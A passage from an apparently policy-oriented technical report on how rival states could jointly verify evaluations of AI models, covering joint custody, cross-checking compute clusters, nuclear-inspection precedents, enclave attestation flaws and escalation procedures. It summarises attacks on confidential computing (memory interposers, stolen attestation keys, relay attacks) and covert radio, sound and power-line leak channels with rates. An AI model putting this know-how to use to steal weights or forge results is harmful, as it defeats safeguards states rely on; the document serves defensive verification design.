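Any form of joint custody lets either state block the evaluation by refusing to open a door. The states can limit this by agreeing on a deadline and on what happens if it is missed. For example, they could agree that the developer state may deploy the model if the evaluator state caused the delay, but not if the developer state did.

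A third-party organisation could manage the site instead. Baker and colleagues think developers would trust it more easily than they would trust a rival, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries for some of the work.

### Each state's processor beside the other's

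Cankaya's design also avoids relying on a mutually trusted chip, because nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its transistors, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

The design uses at least three small clusters of computers with parts from different suppliers. The developer state trusts one cluster, the evaluator state trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters are in a sealed room inside the developer state's data centre, with no ordinary network connection, and might fill only three racks. They all receive the same inputs, and a result leaves the room only if every cluster produces the same one.

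Both states can inspect the optical parts that control what passes between the clusters and the outside:

- A **splitter** joins the glass cores of optical fibres so that each branch carries a copy of the same light. It contains no electronics that could hide a malicious function.
- A **data diode** lets data travel in one direction only. One end has a laser and no light sensor, and the other has a sensor and no laser.

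The developer state also owns a relay on the outgoing link, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light. This removes anything that the evaluator state's cluster might have hidden in the light's colour or timing. A splitter sends a copy of the new light back to the cluster, which can then check that the relay has not changed the message.

Each cluster has a small controller, simple enough for its owner to check thoroughly. The controller sends the heavy calculations to fast, untrusted AI chips and compares the results itself.

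Cankaya designed the system to audit past uses of a model, so an evaluation with secret tests requires some changes. It could run as follows:

1. The states agree on the software and the form of the result. The developer state records a hash of the weights, and the evaluator state records a hash of the tests.
2. The developer state sends the weights into the room through a data diode, and a splitter gives each cluster a copy.
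3. The evaluator state carries the tests into the room on a drive that never leaves. It should not send them over a line from outside, even encrypted. The developer state could record that line, and might have built its own cluster to use a decryption key it already knows.
4. Each controller checks the hashes and has its AI chips run the tests.
5. The clusters compare their scores. If the scores match, the result passes through the relay to both states. If they differ, nothing leaves and the states investigate.
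6. The states wipe or destroy all the clusters before anyone removes them from the room.

Step 5 works only if honest clusters produce identical answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a result slightly and eventually change a word in the answer. Cankaya's solution records everything that affects the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divide the work, the software versions and how many requests they process together. A different kind of chip can then imitate the original arithmetic, though more slowly.

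This design protects the score much better than an enclave does. A state that corrupts its own cluster can block the result, but can't falsify it without also corrupting its rival's cluster. A stolen attestation key would be useless, because neither state relies on attestation.

Secrecy is harder to protect, because every cluster holds the weights and the tests in readable form. The evaluator state could build its cluster to send the weights out by radio or through the power line, and the developer state could try to read the tests the same way. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such hidden signals below a kilobit per second than to eliminate them. At that rate, leaking a trillion weights would take centuries, or about five years with the strongest compression that Brown and colleagues think feasible, but leaking a key would take less than a second.

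At a site abroad, a leaked key would be enough to give the host the whole model, because the host could already have a copy of the encrypted file. If the evaluation took place in the developer state's own building, a rival that had never received the file could not use the key. This is the strongest argument for keeping the evaluation on the owner's premises. Small secrets would still be at risk there, because a short description of the architecture could leak in seconds, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits can matter in this setting.

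A cluster can also send information by disagreeing on purpose. Suppose the clusters release 20 separate scores and the states tolerate at most two disagreements. The cluster can then choose among $1 + 20 + 190 = 211$ patterns of disagreement, enough to send about 7.7 bits. It could send far less if the clusters released one combined score.

The design is a working draft. Cankaya lists the secure installation of the clusters and their power supply among open questions, and has not settled what kind of alarm could reliably report a disagreement to the outside.

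### Precedents from nuclear inspections

Arms control offers better precedents for shared instruments than for shared sites. Cankaya cites two instruments, CIVET and TRIS, which analyse radiation measurements from nuclear warheads without revealing them to inspectors. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can fully inspect, and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no result. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

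The evaluation room follows the same principle, but running a language model takes far more computation than analyzing a radiation spectrum. According to Cankaya, three decades of research on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections have produced only very simple chips. That limited progress supports the decision to give each state its own processor.

Baker and colleagues note that representatives of the inspected state accompany nuclear inspectors at all times. This practice transfers more easily than the first, and the two states could apply it to everyone who enters the evaluation room.

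*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that no hardware can be absolutely tamper-proof, so hardware for AI agreements should meet a standard like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, under which tampering leaves evidence. That standard suits the score because the states can repeat a run if they find signs of interference.

Relying on evidence of tampering does not suit model weights, because they can be copied. The next inspection will reveal that a warhead has been stolen, but a trillion one-byte weights fit on a single drive, and copying them leaves the original unchanged. Evidence of tampering would arrive after the copy was made, so the site has to prevent the theft.

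### A choice for two rival states and one week

Suppose State A has a new model with a trillion parameters, and State B wants a week to test it before accepting its release. The model cost A hundreds of millions of dollars. B's tests are secret, and the two states have no neutral site ready.

B should not host the hardware, because B could steal A's weights and A could never undo the theft. If A hosts alone with an ordinary enclave, B cannot rely on a passing result, because A could attack the enclave. If a cloud company hosts, the company and its home state could also attack it. A neutral data centre would take too long to build for one evaluation, and A would have to send its weights abroad.

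The best choice is a sealed room on state A's territory, away from A's military sites, with one cluster from A and one from state B. A controls the outer doors and searches everyone who leaves. B guards its own cluster, and people from both states are present whenever someone enters. B brings its own controllers and buys its GPUs without telling A which ones it will use.

A and B can leave out the third cluster because they only need to convince each other, and it would be another place the weights could leak from. If B also wanted to persuade other governments, a cluster that those governments trust would be worth the risk.

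The states would have to install the equipment and make the clusters' arithmetic match beforehand. The week itself could look like this:

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect the optical parts, then rehearse with a public model and public questions |
| 2 | Measure how often the clusters disagree, then load the weights and tests |
| 3 to 5 | Three complete runs |
| 6 | Reserve for reruns |
| 7 | Release the combined score, then destroy both clusters |

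If each cluster has an independent 2% chance of an error in a run, the two will disagree in about 4% of runs. They would disagree in all three runs only about once in 16,000 evaluations, so repeated disagreement would be a reason to suspect interference. If a server with eight GPUs costs $500,000, destroying one from each of the two states would cost $1 million, far less than training the model.

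Both states would still take a risk. A could hide a listening device in the building, so B should leave out its most dangerous questions and assume that A may have read the rest. B might learn something about the model's architecture, so A has to decide in advance whether it can accept that.

If A refuses to admit B's guards and machines, B should not accept a score produced on A's territory, and a neutral site becomes the next best option. A neutral site also becomes more attractive if several states want regular evaluations and can share the cost of building it. If only A and B test each other's models, each could host the room where its own model is tested. Each would then have people and equipment on the other's territory and would have to expect the same treatment it gave its rival.

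## Verifying the machines and guarding the site

Joint custody protects two states only if each can tell whether the other has altered a machine or spent time alone with it. Suppose the developer state hosts an evaluation on ordinary servers with enclaves and lets the evaluator state send inspectors and guards. The inspectors would look for an interposer on the memory bus, extra wires on the circuit board and altered boot firmware. They would also have to consider that the host might have stolen the attestation key months earlier. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and governments have tested some solutions.

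### What nuclear inspectors learned about shared equipment

Instruments such as CIVET measure a warhead's radiation but show inspectors only whether it passes, which protects the design. In a review of joint trials with the United Kingdom, the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) distinguishes certification, in which the host makes sure that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets, from authentication, in which the inspectors make sure that nobody has altered the equipment and that its readings are accurate.

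These tasks conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that satisfies both:

1. Both sides design the equipment together.
2. The host examines several identical copies.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the measurement and another to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
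4. The inspectors examine the second copy in their own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the first copy together and then use it.

The host doesn't know which copy the inspectors will take home, so altering any of them is risky. The copy that measured a warhead might still contain secrets, but the inspectors never have to remove it.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, warns that random selection is not a complete solution. Inspectors gain time to examine a copy at home, but they must be certain that nobody has touched either copy since the selection. This is especially hard for large equipment deep inside the host's country.

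The UK and Norway included random selection in a 2010 exercise, with the UK as host. According to a presentation by the UK Government (2012), the host would supply and operate the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes other problems that the exercise exposed. The host would not explain how its warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether someone could get around the seals. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement. Random selection does not solve the problem of faked measurements, because even a genuine instrument gives a false result if the host controls what it measures.

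In 2011 the United States and the UK rehearsed dismantling a mock warhead that contained real fissile material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises two participating laboratories' review of the exercise. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their authentication checks, while the host expected an equal say in them. The host's questions "felt intrusive and controlling" to the inspectors, whose refusals made the host doubt their sincerity. Since this happened between close allies who wanted the exercise to succeed, rival states should agree in advance who may test what, and who may reject a machine.

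The nuclear procedure fits an AI evaluation best when the developer state hosts, because the host then owns the main secret, as in a warhead inspection. If the evaluator state hosts, the visiting developer state needs certification most. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, and they call the practicalities of random selection "not well understood". Their instruments are much simpler than a server, and two states cannot design a modern processor together for one evaluation.

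### Buying the machines and choosing among them

Suppose the host has 40 servers and the inspectors open three at random. If the host has altered one server, they will find it with a probability of 3/40, or 7.5%. If it has altered ten, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \times \frac{28}{38} \approx 59\%$$

This kind of sampling works well against a state that needs many altered machines, for instance to hide a large training run. It is weak here because one altered server can yield an attestation key, and the host needs only that key if the evaluator state accepts reports from all 40 servers. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered server, the inspectors would have to open 38 of the 40.

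Random selection helps more if it also decides which server runs the evaluation. The evaluator state picks one server and rejects reports from all the others:

| Servers altered | Inspectors find at least one | Host succeeds unnoticed if any server's report counts | Host succeeds unnoticed if only one random server's report counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 41% | 11% |
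| 20 | 88% | 12% | 6% |

Ten is the best number for the host in the last column, so its chance of success never exceeds about 11%.

These figures assume that an inspection finds every alteration. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes several levels of inspection, which would reveal different attacks on an enclave:

| Inspection | Would find | Would miss |
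|---|---|---|
| From outside | Damaged seals, gaps in radio shielding | Anything inside the case |
| With the case open | Interposers, added wires, undeclared drives | Changes hidden inside a component |
| X-ray, compared with a known good part | Added chips and altered wiring | Very small changes to transistors |
| Dismantling in a laboratory | Most altered hardware | The most subtle sabotage |

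Inspection cannot show whether the host has already copied a server's keys. The TEE.fail attack took 15 minutes per server, and at that rate a host could extract keys from 40 Intel servers in ten hours. It could then remove the interposer and present 40 unaltered machines for inspection. Selecting machines at random would not help, because the host would already have the keys to all of them.

The servers should therefore come from a seller that the host does not control. The evaluator state could buy them from ordinary dealers in a third country, without revealing their purpose, and let the developer state choose some to examine. This would make it harder for either state to tamper with the machines beforehand, but would not protect against a vendor that has weakened every processor of that model.

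### Transport and joint installation

One unwatched night in a customs warehouse would be long enough for someone to plant an interposer or steal a key, so an escort from each state should stay with the crates from purchase onward. The escorts would notice if someone opened a crate, but they would not know about changes made before they took charge of it.

MacArthur and colleagues recommend building equipment from modules, which are easier to carry and to examine at home. A server suits this approach because its processors are small enough for the escorts to carry by hand. A processor removed from its circuit board and memory produces no memory traffic for an interposer to record. But small parts are easier to swap, so both states should photograph and seal them.

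At the site, both teams open every server they will use, since there are few enough to check them all. They check the memory sockets and the wiring around the voltage regulator, and compare the boards with X-rays of a known good board. They should read the boot firmware directly from its flash chip with their own equipment, because a server running altered firmware could return a false copy. If the server model allows it, they then reset each machine and register its new identity.

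The teams can also install the hypervisor together and keep the machine disconnected from the host's network. The host would then lose the control over ordinary software that it needs for the page-fault, cache and start-up attacks on Intel and AMD processors. This protection lasts only as long as nobody can reach the machine or its management controller. Joint installation would also not reveal a hidden function in the processor or a flaw in the software that both states had approved.

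### Seals and guards

A seal shows whether someone has opened a case. MIRI suggests casting parts in clear resin with reflective particles, whose random pattern is very hard to copy. Inspectors photograph the pattern at installation and compare it with later photographs. In the American and British trials, tools for aligning the camera made these comparisons more reliable.

Seals would reveal an interposer fitted after installation, but not one that was already there. They would also miss an attack through a network cable or a meter on the power supply. The UK–Norway exercise suggests that inspectors need full drawings of the server and its rack, since they cannot judge a seal without knowing the other ways into the equipment. Cankaya assumes that people, cameras or sensors watch the equipment throughout, so seals are not the only defence.

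The 2011 exercise used what the U.S. Department of Energy calls a "Room-within-a-Room". The teams surrounded the dismantlement area with cameras, seals and panels that show tampering, and used radiation detectors to check for material leaving. An evaluation could use a similar inner room, with detectors for electronic devices at its door. The cameras should cover the doors and the server cases but not the screens, which might show tests.

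Guards can stop someone from fitting an interposer or swapping a server, but they cannot see an attack that runs in software. They can also make mistakes. The 2008 exercise showed that inspectors need careful handovers between shifts, and the 2006 exercise highlighted the need to prepare for unusual events. A fire alarm is an obvious way to get the guards out of a room. The two states should agree that the software erases its keys whenever the guards have to leave, and that nobody may use those machines again until both teams have inspected them.

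### Wiping and destruction

After the run, the states wipe the memory and drives so that nobody can recover the weights or tests. Wiping does not reveal an earlier theft, and it would miss a hidden drive or data stored in a small chip on the circuit board. It also leaves the attestation key in place if the processor derives that key from its fuses.

Destroying the servers removes these remaining risks but also the evidence, so the teams should first inspect and X-ray the machines in the room. Neither state can take a used server home for a closer look, because it may still hold the other's secrets, but each can take an unused one from the same purchase.

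### Proving where a machine stands

Without guards, the other state has only the attestation report, which does not show where the machine is. Several schemes add this information:

| Scheme | How it works | Who must be honest, besides the processor's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | A cloud company signs a list of its processors' identifiers | The company |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs a certificate for the machine's identity, which changes after a reset | The owner |
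| TEE Anchor | Any organisation signs a certificate for a processor's identifier | The organisation |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A second security chip, certified by the cloud company, confirms the report | The company and the maker of the second chip |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations witness where a machine is and vote on a shared register | Most of the members |

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal, works with Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves and adds about five milliseconds to verification for Intel enclaves. The organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the vendor.

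*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Data Center Execution Assurance. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer has started. The enclave includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its attestation report. The verifier sends random numbers to the enclave and the TPM and checks that their records of the software agree. A host that runs the enclave on its own machine and borrows a cloud company's TPM would fail verification, because the enclave's report would contain the hash of a different key.

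Flashbots, the company where several of the designers work, adds in its essay *Mind the Gap* that time limits can expose a distant TPM. Such limits would be difficult to rely on, because a detour to a machine 1,000 kilometres away adds only about 10 milliseconds, while Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM to produce its signed record.

All these schemes help a customer who trusts the data centre but fears an impostor elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that it would lose more in reputation and revenue from an attack than it could gain. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. Neither assumption holds if a hosting state runs the data centre.

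The two states could still adapt TEE Anchor. After the joint installation, both would sign a certificate for each processor, and each would reject reports without both signatures. This would block reports from any other processor, but not forgeries made with a key stolen from a registered processor, so the guards would still be necessary.

### When a verified connection leads to another machine

Even a valid report does not protect the other state's secrets if that state sends them to the wrong place. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS, in which a certificate shows whose server is at the other end. "Attested TLS" adds an enclave's attestation to this exchange. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two versions, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard. Both replace the usual certificate with attestation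 evidence, so the customer learns what software is running but not whose server it is.

This permits a diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects the connection to a machine whose attestation key it has stolen, and the customer's checks still succeed. Sardar (2026) notes in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that a key from "any machine in the world" is enough.

Sardar and other colleagues then found relay attacks, which work without a stolen attestation key if the report is poorly tied to the connection. The attacker passes the customer's request to a genuine enclave and presents the enclave's report as its own. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented relays. The flaw affected Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.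 An extensive security review of Meta's system had missed it, according to the abstract of Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

Sardar proposes requesting the attestation after the secure connection is in place and tying it to secrets from that connection. He knows of no attack on this method, but the formal proof is unfinished. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different design, which ties the report to the current connection and checks the server's identity separately.

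Two states can avoid much of the problem. If they accept only registered processors, a key stolen from another machine is useless. They can also encrypt the keys for the weights and tests to a public key in the attestation report, so a relay cannot read them unless the matching private key leaks from the enclave. With staff in the room, they could deliver those keys over a short cable, leaving no network connection to divert.

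### Radio, sound and power lines

A machine can leak secrets without a network connection. Hidden transmitters are one risk, but software can also make ordinary parts send a signal, for instance by changing how hard the processor works. MIRI surveyed published demonstrations, some of which used purpose-built equipment:

| Path | Rate shown, in bits per second | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
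| Radio from ordinary memory modules, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| Ultrasound through 6 metres of air | 180,000 | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | 17 million | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Power line, by varying the processor's load | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, at 1.5 metres | 40 | 6 seconds |

MIRI proposes a metal enclosure around the servers, with bends in the openings for air and cables. Inside, a jammer produces random radio noise. The inspectors' sensors have a copy of the noise and can subtract it, or they can listen when the jammer pauses at unpredictable moments. Air gaps and soft mounts stop vibrations from passing between racks. Cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals, so it falls through air into a transparent tank, where inspectors would also see any hidden cable.

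Filters on the power cables block fast signals but have to let slow ones through. The highest possible rate, $C$, depends on the range of frequencies that gets through, $B$, and the ratio of signal power $S$ to noise power $N$:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

If a filter passes a 10,000-hertz band and the signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry up to 10,000 bits per second. If the noise is a thousand times stronger than the signal, the limit falls to about 14 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about 18 seconds.

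MIRI wants to stop secret computing and the theft of whole models, so it accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second. It estimates that the equipment for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, at most about 0.5% of the racks' price, excluding guards and inspections. An evaluation needs stricter limits because it has to protect keys. For a two-hour run, the states could disconnect the power cable and use batteries inside the enclosure. A server that draws 10 kilowatts would need 20 kilowatt-hours, less than most electric cars store.

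### Would the risk of being caught deter a thief?

Cankaya, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, says a covert adversary is deterred if the probability of detection $p$ times the penalty $L$ exceeds the gain from cheating $G$. MIRI adds that each further layer of checks raises $p$, because the cheater has to get past all of them.

If the other state discovers a false score in time, it ignores the score and the host gains nothing, but a thief keeps the weights even if it is caught. The conditions for deterrence are therefore different:

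$$\text{False score: } pL > (1-p)G \qquad \text{Stolen weights: } pL > G$$

Suppose either form of cheating would be worth $500 million to the host and the penalty would cost it $1 billion. A detection probability of just over 33% would deter falsification, but deterring theft would take more than 50%. If the penalty were only $400 million, even certain detection would not deter theft. At the 7.5% detection probability from the sampling example, the penalty would have to exceed $6.7 billion to deter theft.

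The gain could be much larger than $500 million if the model gave its owner a military or scientific lead. The penalty could also be smaller than the treaty sets out, because the victim may be unable to prove the theft or unwilling to end an agreement it still needs. MIRI contrasts its argument with the ordinary task of guarding a secret, where one mistake can be enough for the defender to lose, and preventing weight theft is a task of that kind.

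Uncertainty about the defenses can add some deterrence. MIRI suggests keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that a cheater cannot know what the sensors would miss. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) observes that even a false appearance of strong security may discourage an attack, "at least for a while". A developer state should not rely on a false appearance to protect its model weights.

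It is much better to catch the host before the weights arrive. A host caught with an interposer before key release has gained nothing and still faces the penalty, so theft then falls under the same easier condition as a false score. The developer state should therefore finish the inspections, the radio tests and a rehearsal with a public model before it sends its weights or releases a key.

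## Responding to a suspected attack or a newly published flaw

An inspection before a run cannot reveal a flaw that only a few researchers know about. The two states may learn of the flaw months later, after the developer state has relied on the result to release its model. A check may also fail during the run, and the states may not know whether a faulty part or an attack caused the failure. They will handle both situations better if they agree beforehand on what to do.

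### How a patched machine proves that it is patched

After a vendor fixes a flaw, a distant verifier needs a way to tell patched machines from unpatched ones:

1. The vendor releases new firmware or microcode with a higher version number.
2. The host installs it and, in most cases, restarts the machine.
3. The chip derives a new attestation key from the new version number, and the vendor certifies that key.
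4. The verifier raises the lowest version it will accept.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) covers Fabricked, one of the start-up attacks on AMD's processors. It lists the fixed firmware for each processor family and the lowest version a verifier should accept, which is 5 for Zen 5 server chips. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's certificate server supplies a certificate for whichever version the machine runs. A valid signature therefore doesn't show that a machine has the latest fix, so the verifier has to enforce the minimum version itself.

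Intel calls its procedure "TCB recovery", after the trusted computing base. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how the company adds the latest signed components to that base. Everyone involved then has to install them, and Intel advises hosts to obtain new platform certificates afterwards. The verifier compares each report with Intel's signed reference data to determine whether the machine is current, out of date, or current but poorly configured.

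### Where the procedures leave gaps

Intel publishes its reference data on an "early" and a "standard" schedule, 12 months apart, and verifiers get the standard schedule unless they request the early one. A state that kept the default could accept an unpatched server as current for a year after Intel had published the data needed to detect it. Intel allows this grace period because an immediate change could deny service to a large share of users whose machines had not been updated. Two states with a few servers don't have that problem and should use the early schedule.

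Even the early data can lag behind the fix. Intel released microcode for a flaw in its Xeon 6 processors, but wrote in the advisory that a recovery "will be planned after public disclosure". Until the recovery begins, the flaw is public but Intel's reference data does not mark unpatched machines as outdated.

AMD often releases a fix long before it publishes a bulletin about the flaw. It released the server fixes for Fabricked between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026. The gap was longer for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD released the server fixes in November and December 2025 but did not publish the bulletin until August 2026.

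This delay lets honest owners update before attackers read about the flaw. In an evaluation, however, it favours the host. The host can compare the new firmware with the old and perhaps work out what AMD changed, while the other state has no particular reason to insist on the update. The other state should therefore always require the newest version, without waiting for an explanation.

Checking for a minimum version number does not always show whether a fix is installed. For the secure-processor flaw, AMD left the bootloader's version unchanged on Milan and told verifiers to check a separate bit in the report. A new version number would have produced a new key, but setting the bit does not, so a host that had already stolen the current key could forge a report with the bit set.

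The verifier also has to get its reference data from a reliable source. Fortanix points out that several versions of Intel's data are valid at the same time, so someone could give a verifier an older version. Each state should download the data directly from Intel. It should also rely on the overall status rather than the accompanying list of known flaws, because Intel has warned that its checking library may omit some of them.

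### Revoking a stolen key

Raising the version number helps after a firmware flaw. If a vendor learns that a particular key has been stolen, it can revoke that key's certificate. TEE.fail built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. After the attack was published on 28 October 2025, Intel told verifiers to fetch a revocation list updated after 9 November. The bot's attestations should fail against the new list, but the sample checking tool that came with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and continued to accept them.

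Each state should therefore download the list immediately before it releases a key. The list covers only thefts that Intel knows about.

### What an update cannot repair

Updates cannot change the processor's circuitry or the keys in its fuses, as Intel's documentation acknowledges. This rules out a repair for several of the most serious attacks:

| Problem | Why an update does not restore trust | What the states can do |
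|---|---|---|
| Interposers that read or alter memory traffic | The memory encryption is part of the circuitry | Guard the machine |
| Stolen root seed on AMD's Milan | The thief can compute the key for every future version | Refuse Milan |
| Processor past Intel's support period | Intel no longer looks for flaws or fixes them | Replace the processor |
| Weights or tests that have already leaked | The thief has a copy | Treat them as exposed |

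For processors past the support period, Intel's reference data no longer gives a positive result after the next recovery, so a verifier on the early schedule will notice. The Milan problem is easier to miss. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first half of the root-seed attack as a "legacy attack" that firmware has prevented since 2021, but a host can still roll back to older firmware to extract the seed.

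A vendor may fix a flaw that its threat model excludes. AMD plans no mitigation for memory interposers, but it fixed the secure-processor flaw as an extra layer of defence, even though exploiting that flaw also requires physical access. A state that plans to buy a few servers should ask the vendor about each flaw separately.

### What was an evaluation in September 2026 worth?

Mior lets a host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its measurement, and Skyfall leaks registers and keys. The Hacker News gives the dates of AMD's fixes:

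| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | Date of AMD's secure-processor firmware for Mior and its microcode for Skyfall |
| September | Two states run an evaluation on an AMD Zen 5 server (hypothetical) |
| Week of 13 November | Researchers publish both attacks |
| November | Planned release of platform firmware for Skyfall to server makers |
| December | Planned release of platform firmware for Mior to server makers |

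Even a careful verifier might not have been safe in September. It could have required the August versions without knowing what they fixed, but the platform firmware did not exist yet. For the earlier BadRAM attack, AMD required minimum versions of both kinds of firmware, released six weeks apart. If Mior also needs both, no affected server was fully protected in September. Meanwhile, the host could have found the flaws itself, since Skyfall builds on a group of flaws that had been public since July 2025.

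Choosing Intel would have avoided these two attacks but not vulnerabilities in general. In the same week, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD had published more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

How much of the September result survives depends first on who controlled the machine. If joint teams had installed the hypervisor and boot firmware and guarded the server throughout, the host could not have used either attack, and the result would still be sound. If the host had the machine to itself, the result is reliable only if it went against the host's interest:

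| Sole host | Result in September | Standing in November | Secrets to treat as exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer state | Pass | Doubtful | Tests |
| Developer state | Fail | Stands | Tests |
| Evaluator state | Pass | Stands | Weights |
| Evaluator state | Fail | Doubtful | Weights |
| Third party | Either | Doubtful if the host favours one side | Weights and tests |

A doubtful result still has some value, because the host may not have known of the flaw. Suppose the evaluator state thought there was a 30% chance that the model was dangerous. An honest test would pass 10% of dangerous models and all safe ones. If the developer state hosts and would fake a pass for a dangerous model with probability $q$, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous is

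$$\frac{0.3 \times (0.1 + 0.9q)}{0.3 \times (0.1 + 0.9q) + 0.7}$$

This is about 4% with no cheating, 7.5% if $q$ is 10%, and 19% if $q$ is 50%. If the host would certainly have cheated, it is 30%, so the evaluator state has learned nothing from the pass. The publication of Mior should raise the evaluator state's estimate of $q$, but by how much is a matter of judgement.

### What each state can do afterwards

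If a pass is in doubt, the evaluator state can ask for a rerun on other hardware under joint guard. The developer state should have to use the hash it recorded in September to show that it is submitting the same weights. If it has already deployed the model, the states need a rule for the period before the rerun. They could agree beforehand that a pass becomes provisional when a relevant flaw comes to light, and lapses if the developer state refuses to allow a rerun within, say, 30 days.

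If the weights may have leaked, the developer state cannot undo the harm. It should plan as if its rival has the model and is studying it for weaknesses. If the state's own defence systems use the same model, the state has a strong reason to replace it.

The evaluator state should retire exposed test questions, but it can still use some of them to look for signs of theft. It can give the developer state's next model 500 old questions and 500 new ones of the same kind. If the model gets 90% of the old questions right and 80% of the new ones, the gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, too large to be chance. A gap of three points, such as 85% against 82%, could easily be chance. The evaluator state should also give both sets to a model that cannot have seen either, to check whether the new questions are harder.

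Not every announcement justifies these measures. On 31 March 2026 a researcher wrote that he had extracted an important SGX key from an Intel chip. Intel (2026) replied eight days later that he had used old flaws on a machine without current updates or the recommended protection. Until then, two states could not have known whether their server was at risk. It would have been reasonable for them to stop releasing keys, but too early to cancel earlier results.

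### A fault or an attack?

A failed check rarely shows what caused it. Cankaya notes that a mismatched hash could come from an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. He cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The vendor's reference data can also be wrong. Intel once had to correct data that required a microcode update to be loaded through the boot firmware, when loading it through the operating system should have been enough. Until the correction, an honest host with a properly patched machine could fail to get the best rating.

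Suppose 5% of honest runs fail a check, the host attacks 1% of runs, and half of those attacks trigger a failure. Then only about 9% of failures come from attacks, so a single failure is a reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone.

Cankaya's system for monitoring AI data centres distinguishes three ways in which a check can end early:

- **Missing or altered evidence.** The monitored state cannot produce data that matches a hash it recorded earlier. It has failed the check outright.
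- **A calculation that does not reproduce.** The records may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the computation was not what the state declared. The parties investigate.
- **Disagreement between the two states' computers.** No result leaves the room, and the parties investigate.

He also proposes that the parties agree in advance on a tolerated rate of faults. Any excess would raise suspicion and start an investigation. One reason for the limit is the leak described earlier, in which a state's own device causes faults on purpose to send out secret information.

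If 5% of honest runs fail, 20 runs will produce more than three failures only about 1.6% of the time, so three would be a workable limit. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but lets a cheater fail more runs without being flagged. The limit should cover only faults with a plausible innocent cause, so an interposer in a memory socket should count as a violation the first time.

### Evidence and escalation agreed beforehand

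Cankaya wants the monitored state to keep its records so that the parties can examine them again with better software. The researchers who carried out Mior, for example, altered the boot firmware so that it left the chip's memory-routing settings unlocked. Inspectors at the September evaluation might not have known to look for this, but if they had saved a copy of the firmware, they could have checked it in November. A copy made before the weights and tests arrive contains no secrets, so both states can take one home.

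The states should also keep the attestation reports, the certificates and reference data they used, the guards' logs, and a record of every start and abort. Skyfall deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, so an unexplained failed start would be worth investigating, although a host that keeps its own log could omit the failure. If a check fails during the run, the states should postpone any planned destruction of the machines and keep them under joint guard.

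Cankaya calls for a procedure of "escalating levels of disclosure and investigation" that ends by attributing the problem to either error or malice. He leaves the investigation itself out of scope, partly because it is a political question, and asks what the field could learn from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For an evaluation, the steps could be:

1. The software erases its keys, both teams stay with the machine, and they sign a joint record of what failed.
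2. They repeat the run on the same machine with a public model and public questions.
3. They compare the firmware, certificates and logs with the saved copies, and repeat the test on a spare machine.
4. They open the server together, with experts from a third country if they disagree about what they find.
5. If they still have no explanation by an agreed deadline, they void the result, count the event towards the limit and rerun the evaluation elsewhere.

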